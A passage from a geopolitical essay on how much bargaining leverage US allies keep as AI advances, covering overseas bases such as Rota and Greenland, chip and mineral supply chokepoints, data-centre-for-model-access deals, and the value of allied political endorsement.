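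The United States would lose a lot by leaving Rota, which has three piers, a large airfield and some of the biggest fuel and weapons stores in Europe. When the US Navy moved its first four destroyers there in 2014 and 2015, it estimated that this freed six others, because ships based in America spend so much time crossing the ocean, training and under repair. At that ratio, it would need 15 destroyers based in America to do the work of the six now at Rota. The War Zone's *What The U.S. Military Could Lose If Trump Cuts Off Trade* concludes that access to the bases could be one of Spain's strongest sources of leverage if Trump acted on his threats to cut off trade. The agreement covering the bases also protects Spain from a sudden US exit. The Spanish Eye (2026) describes six months' notice before a renewal date, up to a year of talks and at least another year to withdraw.

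So Spain had no leverage over the war but a fair amount over its own punishment. The refusal may still weaken Spain's position in the long run. A base is worth less to the patron if the host might close it in wartime, so Washington will value Rota less if it expects a refusal in half the crises that matter. In November, with the review unfinished, Montgomery and Bowman (2026), in *On American destroyers, avoid a self-inflicted wound in Spain*, urged the administration to keep the ships where they were, which suggests that moving them was still possible. Using Gibraltar, the Middle East Forum's preferred substitute, would require permission from Britain instead of Spain, and Britain had also hesitated.

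Granting access did not guarantee better treatment. Germany took in some of the tankers, yet in May the Pentagon announced that it would withdraw about 5,000 troops from the country, according to another article from the Council on Foreign Relations. At the summit, Trump threatened Spain and Denmark while offering F-35 fighters to Turkey, which had bought a Russian air defence system, according to FPRI (2026), an American think tank. Washington had many motives in each case, but hosts got no clear reward for granting access in 2026.

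### Which sites AI can replace

Autonomous systems weaken a host's position mainly by making it cheaper for the patron to operate from far away. Suppose an aircraft flies at 900 kilometres an hour and needs four hours on the ground between missions. From a base 1,500 kilometres from the target, each round trip takes a little over seven hours, including servicing. From a home base 11,000 kilometres away, it takes more than 28. Without the nearby base, the patron still needs almost four times as many aircraft to fly the same number of missions.

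Flying long missions from home instead of from an ally's bases is currently very expensive. In June 2025 seven American B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to Iran and back in about 37 hours, but they needed tankers on the way, and the United States has only 19 B-2s. Uncrewed aircraft have no pilots to tire, and if factories could build them cheaply, a patron might prefer buying four times as many to the rent and political trouble of a foreign runway. The cost of replacing an ally's bases would then fall.

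Other sites matter because of physical limits that better software cannot remove. The Earth's curvature limits a ground radar's range against a low target to roughly 4.1 × (√*a* + √*b*) kilometres, where *a* and *b* are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. A radar on a 400-metre hill can detect a cruise missile flying at 100 metres up to about 123 kilometres away. To detect it from further away, the patron has to put a sensor somewhere else, such as on a satellite.

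| Use of the land | Why the place matters | What could replace it | Likely effect on the host's leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runways for bombers and patrol aircraft | Short flights allow more missions | Long-range uncrewed aircraft and tankers | Falls first |
| Launch sites for small drones | Most fly only tens of kilometres | Drones with longer range, or ships that carry them | Rises near a likely front |
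| Ports | Warships need fuel, repairs and new missiles | Supply ships and larger uncrewed fleets | Falls slowly |
| Early-warning radar | The curve of the Earth limits what it sees | Sensors in orbit | Holds until those sensors are reliable |
| Undersea surveillance | Submarines have to use certain passages | Uncrewed submarines launched from ships | Mostly holds |
| Satellite ground stations | Near the poles, one station can reach some satellites on every orbit | Laser links between satellites | Falls for routine data |

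These judgements are inferences, and the row on small drones is the most likely to surprise a ministry. AI could let one operator control hundreds of cheap drones, but somebody has to store and launch them near the fighting. Japan's westernmost island, Yonaguni, is about 110 kilometres from Taiwan, so it could become more valuable to Washington as such weapons spread. Ports also keep some of their value, because an uncrewed ship has no crew to rest but still needs to come in for repairs that nobody aboard can make.

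Ethiopia's loss of Kagnew shows that a site can lose its value to a patron even when geography seems to make it irreplaceable. The plateau at Asmara was as good for radio in 1977 as in 1953, but Washington had found another way to collect the signals. AI might speed up this kind of change by helping engineers design better satellites and sensors. A host should therefore watch what its patron is building to replace the site, even when no other location could.

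### The cost of being a host

On 23 June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, the large American air base in Qatar, in retaliation for the B-2 raid. The bombers had flown from Missouri and Qatar had no part in the decision, but the base was American and within Iran's reach. Air defences stopped nearly all the missiles, and nobody died.

The war of 2026 was worse, because Iran attacked the Gulf states that host American forces, and one strike killed American soldiers at a base in Kuwait. By September the Pentagon was weighing changes to its forces in Europe and the Middle East, and The National's *Pentagon weighs changes to US 'force posture' in Middle East and Europe* (2026) reported that the war had underlined how vulnerable troops in the region were. The attacks strongly support the fear of entrapment, since the Gulf monarchies were hit in a war that Washington and Israel chose to start.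 But American air defences protect the monarchies' cities as well as the bases, and Iran might have threatened its neighbours even without an American presence, as it has before.

Cheap, accurate drones and missiles weaken this kind of bargain. Hosting a base becomes more dangerous because an enemy can hit it more easily, and the patron values the base less because it may lose the aircraft parked there. As weapons' ranges increase, the host could end up in the worst position if the patron fights from home and no longer pays much for the base, but leaves enough people there to make it a target. A host in that position should ask for air defences, a say over operations that are likely to provoke retaliation, and compensation for damage. If it cannot get them, it may be safer without the base, unless it needs the patron's troops to deter somebody else.

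### Greenland and the danger of irreplaceable land

Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, lies under the shortest path for missiles between Russia and much of the United States. Under a 1951 defence agreement, which lasts as long as the NATO treaty, the United States may operate bases in agreed areas there without paying rent. It had thousands of troops on the island during the Cold War but now keeps one base, Pituffik in the north-west, with an early-warning radar and a satellite ground station.

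Denmark long benefited from this arrangement. Danish historians write of a "Greenland card", meaning that Copenhagen could spend less on defence than Washington wanted because it provided access to Greenland, which was more valuable. In 1957 the prime minister, H. C. Hansen, privately raised no objection to American nuclear weapons in Greenland, although Denmark's public policy was to keep them off its soil.

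Trump has demanded Greenland itself, although a site so hard to replace should normally give its owner more bargaining leverage than almost any other. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him, several of which had sent soldiers to the island. He dropped the threat on 21 January after talks with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, and announced the outline of a deal. But he renewed his claim in Ankara on 8 July, and Denmark promised to defend every inch of its territory, according to Al Arabiya's *Trump says at NATO summit he has ordered cutoff of US trade* (2026).

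In Greenland, the patron wants the land more than it wants the ally. Trump has demanded ownership even though the 1951 agreement already gives the United States most of what it could need for defence. He has argued that countries defend what they own and not what they lease. Ownership would also end the need for a host's consent, so no host could do what Spain did at Rota, ask for rent later or let in a rival. Minerals and ambition probably matter as well.

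Earlier sections assumed that a patron could pay for a base, use a substitute or go without. A much stronger state may also be able to take what it wants, which further limits the price. Suppose a base is worth 10 to the patron, costs the host 2 to provide and has no substitute. Splitting the surplus of 8 evenly would make the payment 6, the host's cost of 2 plus half the surplus. If the patron could seize the base at a cost of 4, counting soldiers, sanctions and lost friendships, it would not agree to pay 6.

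Friendly powers have taken or kept bases against the host's wishes. In May 1940 Britain occupied neutral Iceland, which had turned down an invitation to join the war, to prevent Germany from setting up a base there. The United States still holds Guantánamo Bay under a lease Cuba signed in 1903, which can end only if both sides agree. Washington offers about $4,000 a year in rent, but Fidel Castro's government refused to cash the cheques.

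Denmark is much better protected than either. Seizing Greenland would wreck NATO, provoke the European Union and meet resistance in Congress. In a January 2025 poll, 85 per cent of Greenlanders opposed joining the United States. But Denmark is protected mostly by the other relationships Washington would lose. A patron that no longer needed allied troops, factories or markets would lose less by alienating its allies, so it would have less reason not to take the land, even if the land was as well defended as before. In an age of advanced AI, the most exposed ally may be one that holds territory the patron can't replace and relies for protection on partners the patron no longer needs.

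Such an ally has to be careful about withholding access to raise the price. In the example, a host that asked for only 3 would still cover its cost of 2, and the patron would have no reason to spend 4 on seizing the base. Denmark can likewise let the United States build new radars in Greenland under the 1951 agreement, which leaves the United States less to gain by owning the island. Denmark can also invite other allies to station forces there, so that any seizure would involve them too.

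## Chips, minerals, energy and other supplies

American AI runs mostly on processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and the factories in both places depend on Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. The more data centres the United States builds, the more it needs these suppliers, which means AI has so far made some allies harder to do without.

A supplier with a large market share has leverage only if buyers have few other producers to turn to, need a long time to replace it, and hold small stocks. The supplier's government must also be able to order a halt to supplies and bear the cost.

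Suppose a supplier halts deliveries and the patron needs 24 months to build a replacement. The patron loses 2 a month once its stocks run out, and the supplier loses sales worth 1 a month throughout. The patron loses 36 in total if it has stocks for 6 months but 12 if it has stocks for 18, while the supplier loses 24 either way. By stockpiling more, the patron can therefore go from losing more than the supplier to losing less.

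The war in Ukraine showed how much stockpiles matter. According to CSIS's *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacts Gas Markets Critical to Chip Production*, Ukraine supplied about 70 per cent of the world's neon and 90 per cent of the purified neon used by the American chip industry. The invasion in 2022 shut at least two of the three main producers. Neon prices soared, but chip factories kept running because many companies had built up stockpiles and found other suppliers after a price shock in 2014.

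An industry's size is a poor guide to its leverage. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) puts the specialty gases and chemicals used to make chips at roughly $5 billion, against $1 trillion for the chips themselves. A chipmaker would pay many times the usual price for a gas rather than stop production. But because these supplies are so cheap, a patron can also afford to stockpile them or subsidise a second plant.

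Market share can mislead too. An Austrian company, EV Group, makes 83 per cent of the tools that bond and align silicon wafers, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. Few companies make the furnaces that grow silicon crystals, but they are fairly simple, so other countries could probably learn to build them.

### Congo uranium and Chilean nitrate

In 1940 Edgar Sengier, who ran the Belgian mining company Union Minière, shipped about 1,200 tons of uranium ore from the Congo to a warehouse in New York to keep it from the Germans. The US Army bought the ore in September 1942 for the atomic bomb project. It came from Shinkolobwe, the richest uranium mine then known, where some ore was more than 60 per cent uranium oxide. Most North American ore contained less than 1 per cent.

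The United States and Britain wanted the rest of the mine's output. In September 1944 Union Minière agreed to sell them 1,720 tons of uranium oxide, and the Belgian government gave them first refusal on the Congo's uranium for ten years. In return, the two countries promised to let Belgium take part "on equitable terms" if they ever used the ore for commercial energy.

Belgium's leverage was greatest before there was any atomic energy to share. Only the buyers could decide when commercial use began, and in 1946 Congress banned the sharing of atomic know-how with foreigners. Belgium kept delivering ore and asking for its share. In 1951 it got a surcharge on the ore, which helped pay for nuclear research, and in 1955 it got an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation. By then South Africa, Canada and the American West were all producing uranium, and in 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission decided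 it did not need supply to expand further. The Shinkolobwe mine closed in 1960. Belgium did get some nuclear technology for its uranium, but years late and on terms that Washington largely set.

Chile lost its leverage to a new chemical process. Its northern desert held nearly all the world's natural sodium nitrate, which farmers used as fertiliser and armies made into explosives. For decades, the export tax on nitrate provided around half of the government's revenue. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in the air. The chemical company BASF then tested about 2,500 substances as catalysts, found a way to keep the hot, high-pressure gas from bursting its steel reactors, and opened a plant in 1913.

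The First World War began the next year, and the British navy cut Germany off from Chile. Germany made its explosives from synthetic ammonia instead and fought on until 1918. Chile's exports still reached record levels during the war because the Allies bought so much. Its share of the world's nitrogen supply then fell from more than half before the war to about a tenth in the early 1930s. Chile's record sales in 1916 were a poor measure of its position, because three years earlier BASF had opened the plant that would ruin the Chilean industry.

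### Who supplies the AI industry

The shares below are approximate and are for 2025. The replacement times are for reaching large-scale production, not just a first working plant, and are rough judgements based on how long similar projects have taken.

| Supply | Main producers | Time to replace | Who controls exports in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML of the Netherlands, 100% | 10 years or more | The Hague issues licences, but Washington can stop American parts |
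| The most advanced processors | TSMC, about 90%, mostly in Taiwan | 5 to 10 years | Taipei, and Washington through American tools and software |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, about 80% | 3 to 5 years | Seoul, and Washington through American tools |
| Photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography | Japanese companies, about 90% | 3 to 5 years | Tokyo |
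| Refined rare earths | China, about 90% | 5 to 10 years | Beijing |
| Large gas turbines for power stations | An American, a German and a Japanese company make most of them | 3 to 5 years | Each company's own government |

ASML has the best position of any company in the table. Each of its EUV machines costs around $200 million or more and contains mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. China has spent years trying to copy the machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had a prototype running but had not yet made working chips with it.

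TSMC is slightly easier to replace, because it now makes some advanced chips in the United States. It announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. By then its factories in Taiwan were making more advanced chips, and Taiwanese rules are meant to keep the newest technology in Taiwan.

South Korea has less leverage than one would expect from its share of advanced memory, because the third producer, Micron, is American. Micron makes most of its memory in Asia but is building factories in Idaho and New York.

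Japan has already tried using its chemical exports as leverage. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Tokyo tightened controls on three materials that South Korean chipmakers needed, including photoresists and hydrogen fluoride, which is used for etching and cleaning. No factory stopped, as the South Koreans built up stocks, bought some photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium, and made more of their own hydrogen fluoride. Japanese exporters lost customers, and their sales of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell sharply, although the best photoresists proved harder to replace. Tokyo lifted the controls in March 2023, after Seoul had announced that a South Korean foundation, not the Japanese companies, would compensate the forced labourers. That was largely what Tokyo had wanted, but it came only after nearly four years and a change of president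 in South Korea.

Japanese companies also depend on others for raw materials. Chipmakers use a gas called tungsten hexafluoride to form the tiny connections inside AI chips, and two of its major producers are Japanese. In June 2026, after Beijing imposed export controls on tungsten, the South China Morning Post reported that the gas cost more than $250 a kilogram, triple the price a year earlier. Bazilian, Matisek and Owens (2026), in *China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint*, found that buyers could still get it in July, despite reports that Japanese producers were leaving the business. But chipmakers take 18 to 24 months to approve a new supplier, because impurities can ruin a batch of chips. A country that dominates one stage of production can therefore lose its leverage to whoever controls the stage before it.

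China has given the clearest recent proof that a supplier can change American policy. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks some car factories had to pause production. By early July the United States had lifted its new limits on selling chip-design software to China as part of a deal to restore the supply of magnets. China met all the conditions for leverage and, unlike nearly every other supplier in the table, did not rely on the United States for its defence.

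Undeveloped minerals give an ally much less leverage than supplies its patron already uses. A new mine often takes more than a decade to open, so the patron loses nothing today if the ore stays in the ground. Ukraine signed an agreement in April 2025 that gave the United States a stake in its future mining revenue, but did not get the security guarantee it wanted.

### Electricity

Electricity has become one of the American AI industry's scarcest supplies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that in 2023 new power stations in the United States took an average of five years to connect to the grid. Large transformers, most of them imported, take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. The American manufacturer GE Vernova has sold all the turbines it can build through 2028.

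This gives makers of electrical equipment in Germany, Japan and South Korea plenty of customers but little political leverage. If one government halted sales, buyers could join the queue at a company in another country, which would delay the patron by months rather than a decade.

Electricity exports have not given allies much leverage either. In March 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario responded to American tariffs by putting a 25 per cent surcharge on the power it sold to Michigan, Minnesota and New York. The next day, Trump threatened to double the tariff on Canadian steel and aluminium, and Ontario suspended the surcharge within hours. The three states could buy most of their power elsewhere, while Ontario's steelworks had few customers outside the United States.

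### Washington's control over the same machines

The Dutch government could legally block exports of ASML's machines. It has mostly used this power to do what Washington wanted. From 2019 it withheld permission for ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, after the first Trump administration lobbied against the sale. It later restricted exports of some older machines too.

Washington could have put pressure on the Dutch if they had refused. ASML's EUV light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego firm that ASML bought in 2013. American export law also applies to some goods made abroad with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule. The Commerce Department extended this rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but Washington could withdraw the exemption.

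If the Dutch stopped sales to American chipmakers, both sides would suffer, but the Dutch would suffer sooner. Without its light sources, ASML could not finish new EUV machines for anyone, while American AI companies would go on getting chips from machines already in Taiwan. Those machines need regular servicing, and ASML has told Dutch officials that it can disable them remotely, according to a 2024 Bloomberg report. But disabling them would hurt Taiwan, South Korea and Europe as much as the United States. The Dutch could do enormous damage in the long run, so Washington has to take them seriously, but they would struggle to use the threat to win an argument about tariffs or defence spending.

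Taiwan could cripple American AI by halting processor exports, but it is even less able to use this lever because it relies on the United States to deter a Chinese invasion. Its leverage comes mainly from the harm the United States would suffer if China took or destroyed its chip factories, which is the indirect dependence Snyder described. That gives Washington a reason to defend Taiwan as long as the factories are there.

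The Institut Delors' *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) recommends that Europe use its chokepoints to deter both the United States and China, while offering to cooperate on new markets and cutting carbon emissions. Chokepoints are better suited to deterrence than to extracting concessions. A patron planning to cut an ally off from AI models has to consider that the ally might retaliate even if it badly hurt itself by doing so, but the patron has less reason to expect such retaliation over something minor.

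### Bringing production to America

Washington knows which suppliers it depends on and is trying to depend on them less. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, and in January 2026 Taiwan promised that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Taipei had rejected an earlier proposal by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that half of the chips Americans need from Taiwan be made in the United States.

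The government has also bought stakes in suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. That December the Commerce Department offered up to $150 million to xLight, a start-up developing a stronger light source for EUV machines. If xLight succeeds, ASML will still have its monopoly, but its machines could depend more on an American part.

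An article in War on the Rocks proposes that allies use their industrial capacity to rebuild some industries in the United States in exchange for economic and security support. This may be a good deal for an ally that fears an invasion soon. But the ally would lose leverage, because each finished factory makes the ally easier to replace, while the patron can reconsider its support every year. The ally would keep more leverage by moving older production abroad and keeping its research and newest factories at home, as Taiwan has tried to do.

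Pax Silica, the American-led scheme that the European Union joined in June 2026, ties suppliers to the United States without moving all of their factories there. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign. Members pledge to cooperate on minerals, chips, energy and other supplies for AI, and to depend less on unreliable sources, which mostly means China. The declaration is not binding. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that the administration plans an investment consortium to support it. They also quote its National Security Strategy, which adds $35 trillion of allied output to America's $30 trillion to reach "more than half the world economy". The administration thereby acknowledges that, for now, the United States needs its allies to stay above half.

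In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht sees the basis for a fair exchange in which allies contribute the industries they are already good at and get access to the best models. He thinks German voters would accept making industrial components with American AI much more readily than an expensive attempt to build German models. The exchange has not happened yet, since joining Pax Silica did not restore the EU's access to Mythos.

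Some supporters of the American approach like it because it would be hard to leave. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* says a country that builds on American chips, cloud services and models will face switching costs "that persist for decades", and regards this as a source of stability. This dependence would be more stable for the patron than for the ally, unless the patron found the ally's supplies equally hard to replace. In *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways*, Marks expects middle powers to respond by continuing to acquire chokepoints of their own, which would gradually reduce American leverage.

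### Owning a bottleneck

The best-known strategy for an ally without ASML or TSMC is to find another bottleneck. In his 2025 roadmap, Leicht argued that as AI makes thinking cheap, whatever else limits production becomes more valuable. He suggested that countries look for non-AI industries that AI needs to have effects in the real world. His examples include robotics in Japan and South Korea, industrial data in Israel and Singapore, and manufacturing in Germany. He reasoned that if AI makes every factory several times as productive, a patron competing with China also gains more from each allied factory.

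Leicht acknowledged the objection that AI will also improve American factories and so take away the allies' niches. He answered that comparative advantage, the principle that countries gain by specialising in what they do relatively well, has survived earlier technological changes. That is a good reason to expect trade to continue, but not to expect allies to have leverage, because comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide the gains. In the formula for the base, the patron still buys when *r* falls to 3, but the ally earns very little.

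Winter-Levy and colleagues think that holding a chokepoint is valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable in those that would hurt middle powers most. Their example of success is Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. The investment took decades to pay off, so a country starting now would have to predict correctly what AI will need in the 2030s.

guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, proposes that middle powers pool the chokepoints they already have and bargain together for access to frontier models. This is Emerson's advice to weak parties to combine. It would help most if the members could agree in advance on when to use the lever. The Dutch and the Japanese would bear most of the cost of a halt, while countries with nothing to withhold would share the benefits.

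### Data centres in return for models

Leicht's more specific proposal, called "compute for access" in a February 2026 essay, is for allies to host data centres in return for guaranteed access to models. AI companies are short of computing power, and many American communities have begun to oppose new data centres. An ally with land, electricity and quick permits could help ease the shortage.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht roughly estimated that a country able to offer about a gigawatt within one to two years could probably get an AI company to promise access parity, meaning that the country's businesses and consumers would get each model on the same terms as Americans. A gigawatt is about the output of a typical nuclear power station. He favours a deal with the company over one with the US government, because Washington might bring unrelated disputes into it. The contract and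 the expensive equipment abroad would then give the company a reason to lobby against restrictions.

Speed would be most allies' main difficulty. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a large data centre takes from approval to operation.

| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The estimate for the Emirates does not allow for delays from the Iran war. In the financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its lifetime, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. If the loss grows in proportion to capacity, a one-year delay would cost a one-gigawatt data centre around $5.5 billion. An ally that could build a year faster than the company's next-best site would have that much to bargain with. Building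 in Germany takes a year and a half longer than in the United States, so Germany would have to ask the company to accept a loss. This could change if opposition in the United States grows, since one extra year of delay would put the country behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India in the ranking.

No country has yet obtained what Leicht recommends:

- **Norway** got a data centre project near Narvik, which OpenAI announced in 2025 as Stargate Norway. OpenAI later withdrew from part of it and Microsoft took over. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the talks had the beginnings of an access deal but came before anyone felt an urgent need for one.
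- **The Emirates** got permission to import American chips for a very large site in Abu Dhabi. Leicht thinks they could not have asked for much more, because many in Washington opposed letting them have even the chips.
- **Britain** got the Technology Prosperity Deal, signed during Trump's state visit in September 2025. Within three months Washington had brought food safety standards into the talks and the deal had stalled. OpenAI then backed out of its British data centre project, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

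All three lost Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, along with everyone else. Leicht said the ban did not breach access parity, since Americans could not use the models either. But the order restricted only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, obeying the order would have meant breaking a parity contract. Leicht expects officials to interfere less with ordinary commercial models, and accepts that access to a model like Mythos would also require allied companies to meet American security standards and limit their ties with China.

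A host country would have some leverage once a data centre was running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the revenue of a new 100-megawatt site at nearly $200 million a month, so a one-gigawatt site could earn almost $2 billion a month. They suggest that a bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing power could do real harm by taking it offline. However, the host would lose tax revenue, future investment and probably access to the models. It also could not run the site alone for long, since the American owner could stop sending updates and new chips. Data centres can also attract attacks, as when Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March 2026.

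### Leicht and Caffarra on industrial AI

Leicht's 2026 essay "Alliance Engine" went further. As Caffarra summarises and quotes it in her October reply, he now wants American AI companies and European manufacturers to integrate deeply. Governments would encourage and subsidise joint ventures and relax the rules on industrial data. Europe would supply factories, data and expertise, and America would supply the models. Leicht concedes that hosting foreign data centres is "not a geopolitical strategy" by itself, but argues that allies with manufacturing capacity could capture some of the growth from AI and gain leverage over the American AI industry, since each side would need the other and neither could take everything.

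Caffarra, an economist who works on competition cases, thinks this would produce more dependency, "moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". She thinks the crucial question is who will control the combined system once a factory cannot run without the model, and she doubts that a well-written contract can settle that. She compares the situation to the American internet platforms, on which European companies built businesses believing they would get a fair share.

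Caffarra (2026) developed the economic argument a month later in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*. She argues that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on outside options, and that long-term contracts are almost never enforceable as circumstances change. To be useful, a model would need to take in a company's processes, trade secrets, prices and customer contracts, which would leave the company with no outside option.

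Suppose, for example, that an American model is worth 10 a year to a manufacturer and costs the AI company 1 to provide. The manufacturer could get 7 from an open model, so it will pay at most 3 for the American one. If the two sides split the difference between 1 and 3, the price is 2. Five years later, the manufacturer has rebuilt its machines, software and training around the American model, and switching would be so disruptive that the open model would be worth only 2. The manufacturer would now pay up to 8, so the same split raises the price to 4.5 at the next renewal, although the model is no better.

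Losing one industrial customer would usually hurt an AI company much less than losing the model would hurt the factory, because Europe has many thousands of industrial companies and only a handful of companies build frontier AI. Caffarra notes the same imbalance between two app stores and two million apps. Leicht would presumably reply that the AI company also becomes dependent, because it cannot easily replace a German machine-tool maker's data, but this is true of only a few exceptional manufacturers.

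Leicht's and Caffarra's practical advice overlaps more than the tone of their argument suggests. In his February essay, Leicht also wanted customers to be able to change models, and he recommended contracts that prevent lock-in and a weaker European model as a backup. He accepted that the risk of a cut-off can't be removed entirely. Caffarra wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and notes that open models have narrowed the gap with American ones. If the invented manufacturer spent a little each year to keep the open model usable, its alternative would stay near 7 and the price it pays near 2. Using two American suppliers would also hold the price down, but it would not help if Washington cut off both.

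Caffarra is right about the default outcome, because manufacturers have strong commercial reasons to integrate quickly and little reason to pay for an alternative they may never use. Governments could change that by requiring manufacturers in joint ventures to keep their data in a form that other models can use, and to practise switching models. Brookings recommends starting with critical and regulated fields such as transport, health care and telecommunications, where customers care about reliability and control as well as cost. It also recommends binding, reciprocal procurement among middle powers, so they can negotiate as a larger customer.

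### How AI could speed up the search for substitutes

BASF needed about four years to turn Haber's ammonia experiment into a working plant, and spent much of that time testing catalysts. AI suits this kind of search because it can predict which materials are worth testing and learn from each result. A patron could use it to look for a substitute for a Japanese photoresist or for magnets that use less rare earth material.

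Finding a substitute is only part of replacing a supplier. Suppose the search takes four years, building a plant takes three and getting customers to approve the product takes two. If AI makes the search ten times faster, the total falls from 9 years to 5.4. The supplier can then be replaced in 40 per cent less time, which is a serious loss but far smaller than a tenfold one. To shorten the rest, the patron would need faster construction and testing, and an AI model cannot skip the months a chipmaker spends checking that a new gas does not ruin its wafers.

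China's experience suggests how long the whole process can take without much help from AI. ChinaTalk's *The Chemistry of Chips* reports that China built a world-class industry in chipmaking gases in 15 years. EUV machines would probably take longer, because much of what ASML and Zeiss know comes from decades of building and repairing machines and is not in any publication an AI model could read.

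AI also raises demand for the scarce product while the search for substitutes goes on. A maker of tungsten hexafluoride may have its best years just as its customers work hardest to replace it. Leicht warned in his roadmap that allies will get worse terms as AI becomes more important, so they should negotiate early. High prices strengthen the case for doing so, because they give the patron's companies more reason to look for substitutes and make its government more willing to pay for them.

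Chokepoints are most likely to last where a substitute takes much longer to build and test than to invent, as with lithography machines and advanced chip factories. Allies that supply single chemicals or simpler tools are more likely to lose their leverage, especially if the patron can stockpile these goods while it looks for alternatives. An ally's government can track this risk by counting the patron's test orders and approvals of new suppliers, which begin years before the ally's sales fall.

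## Legitimacy and political support

An ally with no useful army, base or factory can still publicly say that its patron is in the right. Patrons strong enough to fight alone have worked to get such support. In 1950 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, pushed for a multinational force in Korea even though he doubted that the other members could give much military help. According to Henke (2019), who examined how leading states recruited partners for seven military operations from Korea onwards, Acheson wanted to show the Soviet Union that American policy had broad international support and to quiet isolationists at home.

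### How an endorsement works

Most voters know little about a distant crisis, and they know their own president has reasons to exaggerate it. A foreign government that has looked at the crisis can give them a second opinion. If it agrees to take part, some doubters will conclude that the war is justified, or at least that other countries will share the burden, and Congress will have less reason to object.

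Foreign governments want to know how far the patron's aims extend. Alexander Thompson, an American political scientist, argued in *Channels of Power* (2009) that a powerful state can reassure others by taking its plans to the UN Security Council, because this limits its freedom to act. A state with unlimited aims would be less willing to let others question its plans. Governments that believe the patron's aims are limited are less likely to help its enemy, and neighbours are more likely to open their airspace or enforce sanctions.

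All this requires a president who cares what voters or foreign governments think, and an audience that cares what the ally thinks. The ally must also be free to refuse. Suppose a neutral government thinks a patron's aims in a war are equally likely to be limited or expansive, and looks to an ally's reaction to judge which.

| Type of ally | Chance it endorses a limited war | Chance it endorses an expansive war | Neutral's belief that aims are limited, after an endorsement | The same belief after a refusal |
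|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Dependent | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |

A dependent ally would endorse almost anything its patron did, so its approval barely changes a neutral government's mind. Its refusal would still do some damage to the patron's case. AI cannot consent on another country's behalf, but it could make an ally's consent less persuasive by making the ally more dependent.

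### Evidence from American opinion

Presidents often become more popular when the country enters a confrontation abroad, an effect political scientists call a rally. Chapman and Reiter (2004), in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, studied the rallies in all of America's militarised disputes with other states from 1945 to 2001. After controlling for other influences, they found that Security Council support added up to 9 points to the president's approval rating. Other UN actions and the actions of regional security organisations made no significant difference.

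The Security Council's approval may carry special weight because its members include America's rivals, who are free to refuse. But the Council has rarely backed American uses of force, and in Korea and Kuwait, where it did, one state had clearly invaded another. Those wars might have been popular without its approval, and statistical controls can only partly account for that. The result is also discouraging for most small allies, since few of them have a seat on the Council at any one time.

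An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers decide who hears about an endorsement. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) asked Americans about an imaginary US intervention in East Timor. Endorsements by international institutions raised support among people who valued the institution and among people who lacked confidence in the president. People who trusted the president and cared little for the institution had no obvious reason to be swayed by its endorsement.

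A president who relies entirely on loyal supporters might therefore gain little from foreign approval. However, a survey experiment from just after the 2016 election, described on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, suggested that UN backing could raise support for Donald Trump's policies even among Republicans. The experiment is ten years old, though, and answers about imaginary policies may not predict how people react to a real war with casualties and rising petrol prices.

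### What Washington has paid for company

Allies whose endorsement is valuable should be able to get something in return for it, and many have. Henke distinguishes subsidies that cover the costs of sending troops from unrelated political side deals, such as debt relief or a trade agreement. Some recipients want to help but are poor. Colombia's government was eager to fight communism in Korea, but it sent 1,068 ground troops only after Washington clarified that it would help pay for them. Others are reluctant states whose participation the patron particularly wants, or opportunists who see a chance to bargain.

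In an extreme case of opportunism, South Africa threatened in September 1951 to withdraw from Korea unless it got new jets. The Truman administration sold it aircraft that usually cost $58,000 for $5,447 each, and began shielding its apartheid policies from criticism at the UN. Moscow was telling the world that the American war lacked international support, so even a small contingent's departure would have embarrassed Washington.

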